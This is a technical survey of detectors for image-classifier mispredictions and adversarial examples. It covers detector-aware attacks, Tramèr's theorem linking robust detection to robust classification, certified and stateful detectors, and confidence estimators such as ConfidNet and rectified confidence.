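Setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions is a convention, and other thresholds may work better. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the threshold. They tested four detectors, including MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, on six classifiers. Each test mixed ordinary images with one of nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar images, three kinds of corruption, and the attacks FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The detector had to reject wrong predictions, whatever their cause.

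Thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues chose them using examples of the same threat as in the test, which a defender seldom has. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not make up for lacking these. When the threat was unknown, the best method was to choose the threshold using only ordinary images, maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. A threshold that catches 35% of errors and accepts 95% of correct predictions has a geometric mean of 0.58, while one that catches 60% and accepts 85% has 0.71. This method beat the 95% rule on such balanced measures, although it rejected more correct predictions.

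### Running costs

Capelli and colleagues measured the extra time each detector needs per image, as a multiple of the time for one run of the classifier.

| Detector | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Rel-U | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| MACS | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 25 | 47 |
| Feature squeezing | 290 | 180 |

MSP adds almost no computation, since the classifier computes it anyway. Feature squeezing seems prohibitively slow, but nearly all of its running time goes to altering the images, mainly with the filter that averages similar patches. It needs only three extra runs of the classifier, so a faster filter could make it much faster. Compression takes up most of the running time of MACS, about 90% on VGG16 and 60% on ViT-B/16.

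### Other comparisons

Kalita and Singh's October 2026 study, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reached much the same result for stability scores. They altered each image in six mild ways: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their score is the average of the share of altered copies that keep the predicted label and 1 minus the average change in confidence. In every model family, the score was worse than MSP at detecting mispredictions on clean images. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The score was better than MSP at separating clean images from PGD images with a budget of 2/255, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37.

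Kalita and Singh also explain why stability adds so little on clean images. They prove that an alteration can change the label only if

lead of the predicted class ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

where the lead is the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose the lead is 5, and blurring lowers the top logit by 2 and raises the runner-up by 2. The length of the change is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, and √2 times that is 4, so the label must stay the same. Whether a label changes therefore depends on the lead, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Stability can reveal additional errors only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead. In their clean data they hardly did: at a fixed lead, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. An attack makes the lead itself misleading, and the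 movement of the logits then becomes useful. Stability also helped on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, but this gain did not carry over to kinds of corruption that the researchers had not used in training.

At least two studies had tried detectors of attacks or unfamiliar images on natural errors before Capelli and colleagues, who write that nobody had. One of them, Lust and Condurache's *GIT* (2023), tested four detectors on natural errors, three kinds of noise, four attacks and unfamiliar images. The GIT detector extends GraN, the gradient-based detector, by using several filtered copies of the image. Lust and Condurache used only FGSM images to train the detectors that need training. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, AUROC on natural errors was 0.894 for GIT, 0.803 for GraN and 0.772 for the Mahalanobis distance. The study did not include MSP, which usually does better on CIFAR-10.

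Their most useful result concerns training data. The table gives GIT's AUROC on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

| Tested on | Trained on natural errors | Trained on FGSM | Trained on all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.613 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| FGSM | 0.527 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| BIM | 0.469 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| DeepFool | 0.170 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
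| House numbers | 0.467 | 0.739 | 0.813 |

GIT found natural errors almost as well when trained on FGSM images as when trained on natural errors. Training on natural errors did not transfer as well to attacked images, and GIT then ranked most DeepFool images as less suspicious than clean ones. Attacked images were therefore the better training data for using GIT on both tasks.

For the attack rows, Lust and Condurache adjusted each attack to succeed on half of the images and counted the failed attacks as correct predictions. These rows therefore do not measure adversarial detection in the usual sense, and a detector that responded only to tampering would score about 0.5. The adjustment also leaves the attacked images close to the decision boundary, so the results provide little evidence of how the detectors handle attacks that push an image deep into the wrong class.

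The other earlier study, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), compared six detectors in 54 tests. It scored each detector on flagging unusual inputs, including attacked images, and on flagging wrong predictions, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the most errors but did not stand out at catching unusual inputs. The study pooled attacks with corruptions and unfamiliar images, so it does not give a ranking for attacks alone.

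Guérin and colleagues also found a simple improvement, drawing the boxes using only the training images that the classifier gets right. This raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

### Running two detectors together

MSP is strong on natural errors and feature squeezing is strong on PGD, so an obvious plan is to run both. On VGG16, at the common threshold, each detector flags 5% of correct predictions. MSP catches 35% of natural errors and 15% of successful PGD attacks, while feature squeezing catches 24% of natural errors and 68% of successful PGD attacks.

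Suppose the system receives 10,000 clean images and 1,000 images from successful PGD attacks, and the classifier gets 7,700 of the clean images right and 2,300 wrong. If the detectors raise alarms independently within each group, the expected counts are as follows.

| Rule | Correct predictions flagged | Natural errors caught | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 385 | 805 | 150 |
| Feature squeezing alone | 385 | 552 | 680 |
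| Reject if either flags | 751 | 1,164 | 728 |
| Reject only if both flag | 19 | 193 | 102 |

The "either" rule has a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, almost the sum of the two detectors' rates. Adding feature squeezing to MSP catches 359 more natural errors and 578 more attacks, but also discards 366 more correct predictions.

Capelli and colleagues did not publish how often the alarms coincide, so independence is an assumption. If the alarms overlapped as much as possible, the "either" rule would flag 385 correct predictions, 805 natural errors and 680 attacks. If they never overlapped, it would flag 770, 1,357 and 830. The true counts for clean images probably lie between those for full overlap and independence, since a near tie between two classes lowers confidence and makes the prediction unstable.

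Whether the second detector is worth using depends on how common attacks are. With 10 attacked images instead of 1,000, it would catch about six more attacks for the same 366 extra false alarms. It would still catch the 359 natural errors, but a stricter confidence threshold that discards the same number of correct predictions might also catch them, without extra computation. Keeping the combined false alarm rate at 5% would limit each detector to flagging about 2.5% of correct predictions, so each would miss more bad inputs.

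Another option is to merge the two scores into one before setting a threshold, but the result then depends on the examples used to choose the weights. Lee and colleagues tested a logistic regression that combined kernel density with MSP. In one test on BIM images, its AUROC was 0.968 after training on BIM but 0.031 after training on FGSM. This is probably because FGSM often leaves confidence low while BIM raises it, so the regression trained on FGSM learned to treat high confidence as a sign that an image was not adversarial.

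Merging scores can also worsen detection on natural images. Shin and Kim tested SIRC, which combines the softmax score with a measure of unusual features, in the same 385 conditions as their own detector, CANARY. SIRC's AUROC was at least as high as that of MSP in only 215 of them, and at most 0.039 lower in the rest. CANARY avoids such losses by choosing its weights on ordinary validation images, but this could leave it open to attack. For a ViT-B/16, it gives confidence a weight of 0.95. Suppose an attacked image has higher confidence than any correctly classified validation image, and features more unusual than 99.9% of them. Its score is 0.95 × ln 1 + 0.05 × ln 0.001 = −0.35. A clean image in the middle of both rankings gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so CANARY would rate the attacked image as safer. A separate threshold on the feature score would flag the attacked image regardless of its confidence.

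## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits of robust detection

The attacks in Capelli and colleagues' comparison targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows the detector can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, so a test using classifier-only attacks doesn't show whether a detector would withstand this attacker.

### Sampling errors and searching for them

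Natural errors do not depend on the detector. A random test set contains a fair sample of the errors the classifier will make later, as long as the images keep coming from the same source. If a misprediction detector catches 80 of 100 natural errors, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run detection rate is about 71% to 87%. If it catches 800 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 77% to 82%.

No such sample exists for attacks, because the attacker chooses the input after the defender has fixed the detector. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3780 versions of one image. Suppose one in a billion of these versions fools both the classifier and the detector. A million random tries would have a 99.9% chance of finding none, but an attacker who follows gradients may find one in a few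 dozen steps.

A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is only an upper limit on the rate against the worst attack. A detector could catch 99% of PGD images and none of the images designed to evade it.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) use Kerckhoffs's principle to justify testing against an informed attacker. Under this rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

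### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack doesn't limit the size of the change to an image, so any protection a detector gives is measured by the increase in the average L2 change. Three of the detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

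| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | All attacks succeeded on MNIST; average change rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network applied to the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | All attacks succeeded on MNIST; change rose from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network on an inner layer | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded; change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
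| PCA of the pixels | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier limited to the main PCA directions | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | First stage caught 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST; change rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
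| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded; change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks that stopped at the boundary | Evaded with no larger change |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them, partly because the original tests used weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA, but had far more misses and false alarms on the Carlini-Wagner attack.

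Results on MNIST were also misleading. The PCA detector worked there because the digits have black borders, which the attack had slightly brightened. CIFAR-10 images have no such borders, and the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images. Kernel density detection relies on attacked images having a lower density than clean ones, but 80% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had a higher density than their originals.

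Dropout was the hardest detector to evade. It still caught 60% of the images from the first detector-aware attack, and only a second attack with a different objective reached 98% success. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, dropout would have looked fairly secure. The average L2 change to CIFAR-10 images was 1.1, which they describe as imperceptible but which is more than twice the limit that is now usual. Dropout might have appeared to offer some protection in a test with that lower limit.

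Keeping the trained detector secret helped little. An attacker who knew the method but had to train a copy on different data still succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class detector. Against the dropout detector, the attacker succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% when the change to the image was 15% larger.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property distinguishes adversarial examples from natural images. They advised researchers to test detectors with strong iterative attacks, show that detector-aware attacks fail, report both true and false positive rates, use datasets besides MNIST, and release their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no released code.

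### A detector based on logit statistics

In 2019 Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann presented a stability detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. The noise partly undoes the perturbation from the usual attacks, so the true class's logit rises relative to the predicted class's. By checking for such shifts, the detector caught 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with a false alarm rate of 1%.

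Hosseini and colleagues tested this detector on a ResNet-56 with attacks limited to 8/255. They also trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the same logits. They then produced adversarial examples whose logits, both with and without noise, resembled those of clean images of the target class. The table gives the share of attacked images caught when 5% of clean images raise a false alarm.

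| Detector | Attack on the classifier alone | Detector-aware attack suggested by Roth and colleagues | Imitation of clean logits | Attack on the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | not applicable |
| Trained network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | not applicable |
| Network retrained on imitations | not tested | not tested | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained over 25 rounds | not tested | not tested | 83.1% | 2.9% |

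The detector flags only 2.2% of attacked images, a lower rate than for clean ones. Roth and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows about the detector, but the attack they suggested was much weaker than the imitation attack. Testing a detector against a weak attack therefore gives little evidence of its robustness, even if the attack takes the detector into account.

Retraining did not solve the problem either. In each of the 25 rounds, Hosseini and colleagues attacked the current detector and trained it on the resulting images. The final detector caught most of the imitations but almost none of the images designed to evade it. They conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one classifier, one dataset and two kinds of detector.

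### Hidden gradients and later tests

A detector can defeat an attack by making the detector's gradient useless to the attacker. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) does this deliberately. It rounds the activity in a late layer to a coarse code and compares the code with stored examples. A small change to the image usually leaves the score almost unchanged, so an attacker gets little indication of how to change the image.

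Lu and colleagues found this highly effective. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was also less confident on images from detector-aware attacks, with a mean confidence between 69% and 75%, compared with 95% on clean images. A threshold on the ratio of the two highest probabilities rejected 44% to 63% of the attacked images and 7% of the clean ones.

Adversarial examples may still exist when a gradient-based search fails to find them. *Learning to Verify* warns that hidden gradients can make a defence look more robust than it is, and recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

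*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector based on inconsistencies between layers and follows this approach. For the attack, the researchers used smooth approximations in place of the parts of the detector that block gradients, and also ran an attack that needs no gradients. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector on its own had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under the detector-aware attack.

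By 2026, testing detectors against detector-aware attacks had become common. *GraphRectify* (2026) includes one in its final evaluation because earlier detectors that looked reliable often failed against such attacks. The 2026 tests of GeoDetect and the response-profile detector also included them.

### What robust detection means

These failures don't rule out a better detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations half as large.

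In the theorem, a "detector" is a whole system, f, that takes an image and either returns a label or rejects. Let x be a clean image with true label y, let d be the distance between images, and let ε be the perturbation budget. The system is robust on x if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives the clean image its correct label, so f(x) = y.
2. For every image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, it either returns y or rejects.

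The *robust risk with detection* is the probability that a random clean image fails either condition. The robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. The first condition excludes the trivial defence of rejecting everything, because rejecting a clean image counts as a failure.

For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk is simply 1 minus its robust accuracy.

### From a detector to a classifier

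Suppose a detector has an error rate of α on clean images, counting rejections as errors, and a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr proves that the detector can be converted into a classifier with an error rate of at most α on clean images and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

The classifier works as follows on an image x̂, which may be perturbed:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
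2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

An example with images as points on a line shows why this works. A clean cat image is at 0, and ε = 8. The detector labels every point from −3 to 3 "cat" and rejects all other points up to a distance of 8 from the clean image. Beyond that, it may return any label. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches all points within 4 of the input, from 0 to 8. The only accepted points there are those from 0 to 3, so it returns "cat". If the attacker could move the cat to 6, the search would run from 2 to 10 and might find a point at 9 that the detector labels "dog". The guarantee therefore covers only changes of up to 4, which is half of ε.

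The proof assumes that the classifier gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x, and shows that the detector must then fail on x as well. There are three cases:

1. The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector is not robust on x.
2. The detector rejected x̂, and the wrong label came from another image, x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore accepted a wrongly labelled image within ε of x.
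3. The detector rejected every image within ε/2 of x̂, and the classifier guessed. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must have rejected x, which also counts as a failure.

The detector therefore fails on every clean image on which the classifier fails, so the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 can't exceed the detector's robust risk at ε.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits "yes" as 111 and "no" as 000. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest codeword. For example, 001 is one flip from 000 but two from 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's theorem, clean images correspond to codewords and perturbations to noise.

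### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector with a robust risk of at most β at distance ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose this detector accepts a wrong label for some x̂ within ε of a clean image x. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the image halfway between x and x̂. That image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

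The second conversion can lower accuracy on clean images. The detector rejects any clean image near one that the classifier labels differently, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Why a slow classifier matters

Neither conversion is practical, because each requires searching an enormous number of images. Tramèr argues that the first conversion is still a useful check on claims about detectors. The resulting classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, but it needs unlimited computing time to label an image. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either the detector is a breakthrough in classification or its results are overstated.

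This reasoning assumes that extra computing time doesn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true, but gives two reasons to believe it. For one artificial task, earlier work proved that robust classification needs more data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty was in generalising to new ones. Later progress has come from larger networks as well as more data, so computing power matters in training. But the classifier in the theorem uses its extra computation only after training, and nobody has shown that this brings a comparable gain.

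The theorem also extends known limits on robust classifiers to detectors. For some tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high accuracy on clean images must have a high robust risk at a budget ε. Any detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at 2ε. Tramèr gives the detector's budget as ε/2, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem turns a detector into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. Limits that depend on computing time don't carry over, because the classifier constructed in the theorem's proof is slow.

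### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers didn't report robust risk with detection, so he estimated a lower bound on robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

JTLA, the detector that compares the classes of an image's neighbours at every layer, is one example. On CIFAR-10 it had a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of at most 19%, and the classifier's error rate was 5%. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the bound is 56%. The implied accuracy could be higher, because the sum may count an image twice. This bound can't be calculated for papers that report only an AUROC.

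One of the largest discrepancies involves a CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Its results imply a robust accuracy with detection of 75% for L2 perturbations up to 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then exist with a robust accuracy of 75% for perturbations up to 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

The table gives the results for Miller and colleagues' detector and others discussed in earlier sections or above.

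| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
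| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. JTLA's MNIST result cannot hold in the worst case, because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often turn one into the other. The JTLA tests used detector-aware attacks, but evidently not strong ones.

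Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance, although a detection rate for particular attacks isn't necessarily such an estimate. Many of the published measurements could be correct for the attacks tested, but the theorem makes it implausible that they would hold against every attack.

Passing the check also doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, yet Hosseini and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to at most 2.2%.

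### The comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr made these comparisons. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 75.28%, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% when researchers adapted the attack to its design.

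The best current figure is therefore 73.71%, for a large 2024 network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network in first place.

On ImageNet, the most robust classifier that Bunzel lists reaches 62.12% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images. This classifier also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network trained on about a billion images from outside ImageNet.

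The results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard reaches 73.71% at 8/255, and it can't do better at 10/255 because robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The gap has shrunk from 22 points but is still more than 7, so the implied classifier would beat every entry on the leaderboard.

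The L2 claim by Miller and colleagues is harder to update because the comparison needs a result for a budget of 1.45. The best L2 result that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10, 87.28%, is for a budget of only 0.5.

The converse theorem gives a target for future detectors. If 73.71% is the true robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, then a slow detector exists with at least that robust accuracy at 16/255, but it might reject or mislabel about a quarter of clean images.

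### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within the budget can cause an undetected error on a given image. Their robust accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum rather than an estimate that a better attack could lower.

Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021). Certified accuracy was 39% for the classifier at 4/255 and 37% for the detector at 8/255. It was 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255. These results closely match the theorem's factor of two, and the detector is fast enough to use.

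This match supports the theorem's practical relevance, but it involves only two defences. Computing time also helps more with certifying a robust classifier than with finding one. With unlimited time, someone could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. So a certified detector that beat the prediction would have been less surprising than an uncertified one that beat it by as much.

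Certification also gives a practical version of the converse construction. A system can reject an image whenever it fails to certify that the classifier assigns the same label to all images within ε/2. Certification methods sometimes fail to certify images that are robust, so this system may reject more clean images than the slow detector in the theorem.

### Attacks outside the theorem

The theorem still allows useful detectors. A detector might do in milliseconds what the best robust classifier could do only through a computationally infeasible search. A detector with a robust accuracy of 73% at 16/255 would be consistent with the robustness of current classifiers and still valuable, but the theorem makes much larger advantages implausible.

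The proof also depends on a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The measure used for adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, does not. It counts the pixels in one connected area and doesn't limit how much those pixels change. If one patch turns x into x̂ and another patch elsewhere turns x̂ into x′, then x and x′ differ by two separate patches, which the definition doesn't allow, so the second case of the proof fails.

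This leaves open whether detecting patches is easier than classifying patched images correctly. Existing patch detectors still have trouble with attackers who know how they work. *SpaNN* (2025) tested several detectors on an object-detection task, using an attack designed to evade the SpaNN detector. The attack also lowered the detection rates of two other detectors, Jedi and Themis, without targeting them. Their rates fell well below those their own papers reported against detector-aware attacks.

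The theorem covers only the worst image within the budget, so it doesn't limit performance against attackers who cannot find that image. Someone attacking an online service may have to submit thousands of similar images to learn how the classifier responds. A *stateful* detector checks for such series of queries instead of evaluating each image alone.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a stateful detector that stopped every attempt by two query-based attacks, HSJA and Boundary Attack. In one test, the same attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight, an earlier stateful detector. OARS, an attack designed to evade such detectors, succeeded against the new one, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The new detector is useful against attackers with limited access, but it would not stop someone who has a copy of the classifier and can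 search for adversarial examples offline.

### Perturbed inputs with correct labels

The theorem's second condition lets the system return the correct label for a perturbed image. A classifier that labelled every perturbed image correctly and never rejected anything would score perfectly without detecting any tampering. The theorem is therefore about avoiding wrong answers under attack, which is closer to misprediction detection than to adversarial detection as defined in this report.

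It still limits adversarial detectors. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on clean images, and a detector flags every perturbed image within ε and no clean ones. Together they have 95% robust accuracy with detection at ε, so there must be a slow classifier with 95% robust accuracy at ε/2. Perfect detection of tampering would thus imply a breakthrough in classification, but the converse does not hold.

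### Why natural errors face no such barrier

Catching a natural misprediction does not count as a success in the theorem, because the first condition fails whenever the classifier mislabels a clean image, even if the system rejects it. With a budget of zero, the construction has no neighbouring images to search, and the theorem shows only that a detector can be turned into a classifier that is at least as accurate on clean images.

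Better detection of natural errors also doesn't require a better classifier. Suppose a two-class classifier has 95% accuracy on half of the images and 65% on the other half, so its overall error rate is 20%. Rejecting the second half lowers the error rate among accepted images to 5%. We can't use the rejection score to correct the rejected predictions, because switching their labels would lower accuracy on that half from 65% to 35%.

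In a two-class task, switching the label of every image that a perfect misprediction detector rejects would give a perfect classifier. With ten classes, a rejection rules out only one label, and guessing among the other nine would raise a classifier's accuracy from 90% to just 91.1%.

Ambiguity limits how well a detector can find natural mispredictions. When images with the same features belong to different classes, no score based on those features can separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones. But no attacker is searching for images on which the score fails, so an ordinary test set can show how well the detector works.

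## Rejecting wrong predictions under attack

Tramèr's theorem limits how well any system can avoid wrong answers under attack, but it doesn't determine which inputs the system should reject. Pang and colleagues argue for rejecting inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, perturbed or not, basing their case mainly on adversarially trained classifiers.

The adversarially trained network of Pang and colleagues still labelled 53.58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. Given 1,000 of these attacked images, a perfect adversarial detector would reject them all, including about 536 that the network had labelled correctly. The most robust classifier on RobustBench now gets about 74% right at a perturbation size of 8/255, so the same detector would reject about 740 correct answers.

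### True confidence as the ideal score

True confidence, the probability a model assigns to the correct label, equals the ordinary confidence when the prediction is right and is lower when it is wrong. Pang and colleagues compared the two as rejection scores, with thresholds meant to reject at most 5% of correct predictions. The table gives the accuracy of the accepted predictions for their adversarially trained network.

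| Images | No rejection | Confidence | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

For the ordinary classifier under PGD, the figures were 0.18% and 100%. The 100% is less useful than it looks because the classifier gets only about 22 of the 10,000 attacked test images right, so even a perfect score would reject almost all of them. The adversarially trained network gives thousands of correct answers to keep.

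True confidence doesn't perfectly separate right from wrong predictions for the adversarially trained network, which spreads its probability more widely. Suppose the network gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three classes, and the first is correct. On another image, it gives 0.55 to a wrong class and 0.45 to the correct one. The true confidence is 0.40 for the right prediction and 0.45 for the wrong one, so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

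### How ConfidNet estimates it

Corbière and colleagues built ConfidNet to estimate the true confidence from the image alone. They designed it for natural errors, with no attacker in mind. They start from two facts about a classifier with K classes:

- If the true confidence is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2.
- If it is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because at least one other class must have more than 1/K.

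On CIFAR-10 this leaves a range from 0.1 to 0.5 in which the prediction could be right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found little overlap between right and wrong predictions in that range, perhaps because ordinary networks are overconfident and put nearly all the probability on one class.

They train the estimator in two stages. First they freeze the classifier and feed its last-layer features into five new layers, which output a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the true confidence, which they can compute because the training images have labels. Then they copy the layers that produce the features and train the copy too, which gives the estimator its own features without changing the classifier's predictions.

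The table compares ConfidNet with ordinary confidence on natural errors. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area, confidence | Precision-recall area, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.978 | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.988 | 35.1% | 45.9% |
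| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.850 | 48.5% | 50.5% |

ConfidNet is better in every row, but the AUROC gains are below one point, and it did slightly worse than confidence on CIFAR-100 in the later FD-Shifts benchmark. One difficulty is that ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but on only 66% of validation images. Training ConfidNet on held-out images didn't solve this, because a small held-out set also contains few errors. On MNIST with one hidden layer, training on held-out images lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 57.3% to 33.4%.

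Learning a probability gave 49.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.0% for learning a right-or-wrong label. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the probability carries finer information about each prediction. The follow-up paper *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) sets a threshold on the estimate to decide which predictions to reject.

Corbière and colleagues also proposed creating errors artificially, for instance by adversarial training. Such training supplies plenty of them.

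### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues train the classifier and the estimator together on perturbed images. Their estimate, *rectified confidence*, is the ordinary confidence c multiplied by a learned factor A between 0 and 1:

R = c × A

The ideal factor is A* = (true confidence) / c, which is 1 when the prediction is right. If the classifier gives 0.7 to "dog" and 0.2 to the correct label, "cat", the ideal factor is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and R is 0.2. A small two-layer network computes A from the same features the classifier uses and adds about 1% to the training time. The network's loss is lowest when R equals the true confidence. This loss treats the true confidence as a fixed target, so it can't move the classifier's own probabilities away from their best values.

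The argument for combining two scores depends on a lemma about two inputs, both predicted with confidence above 1/2, where the first prediction is right and the second is wrong.

1. For the right prediction, true confidence equals confidence, so it is above 1/2.
2. For the wrong prediction, the correct label gets at most 1 − c, which is below 1/2.
3. A threshold of 1/2 on true confidence therefore separates them.

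The cause of the error plays no part in the proof. It could be an attack, blur or an ordinary mistake.

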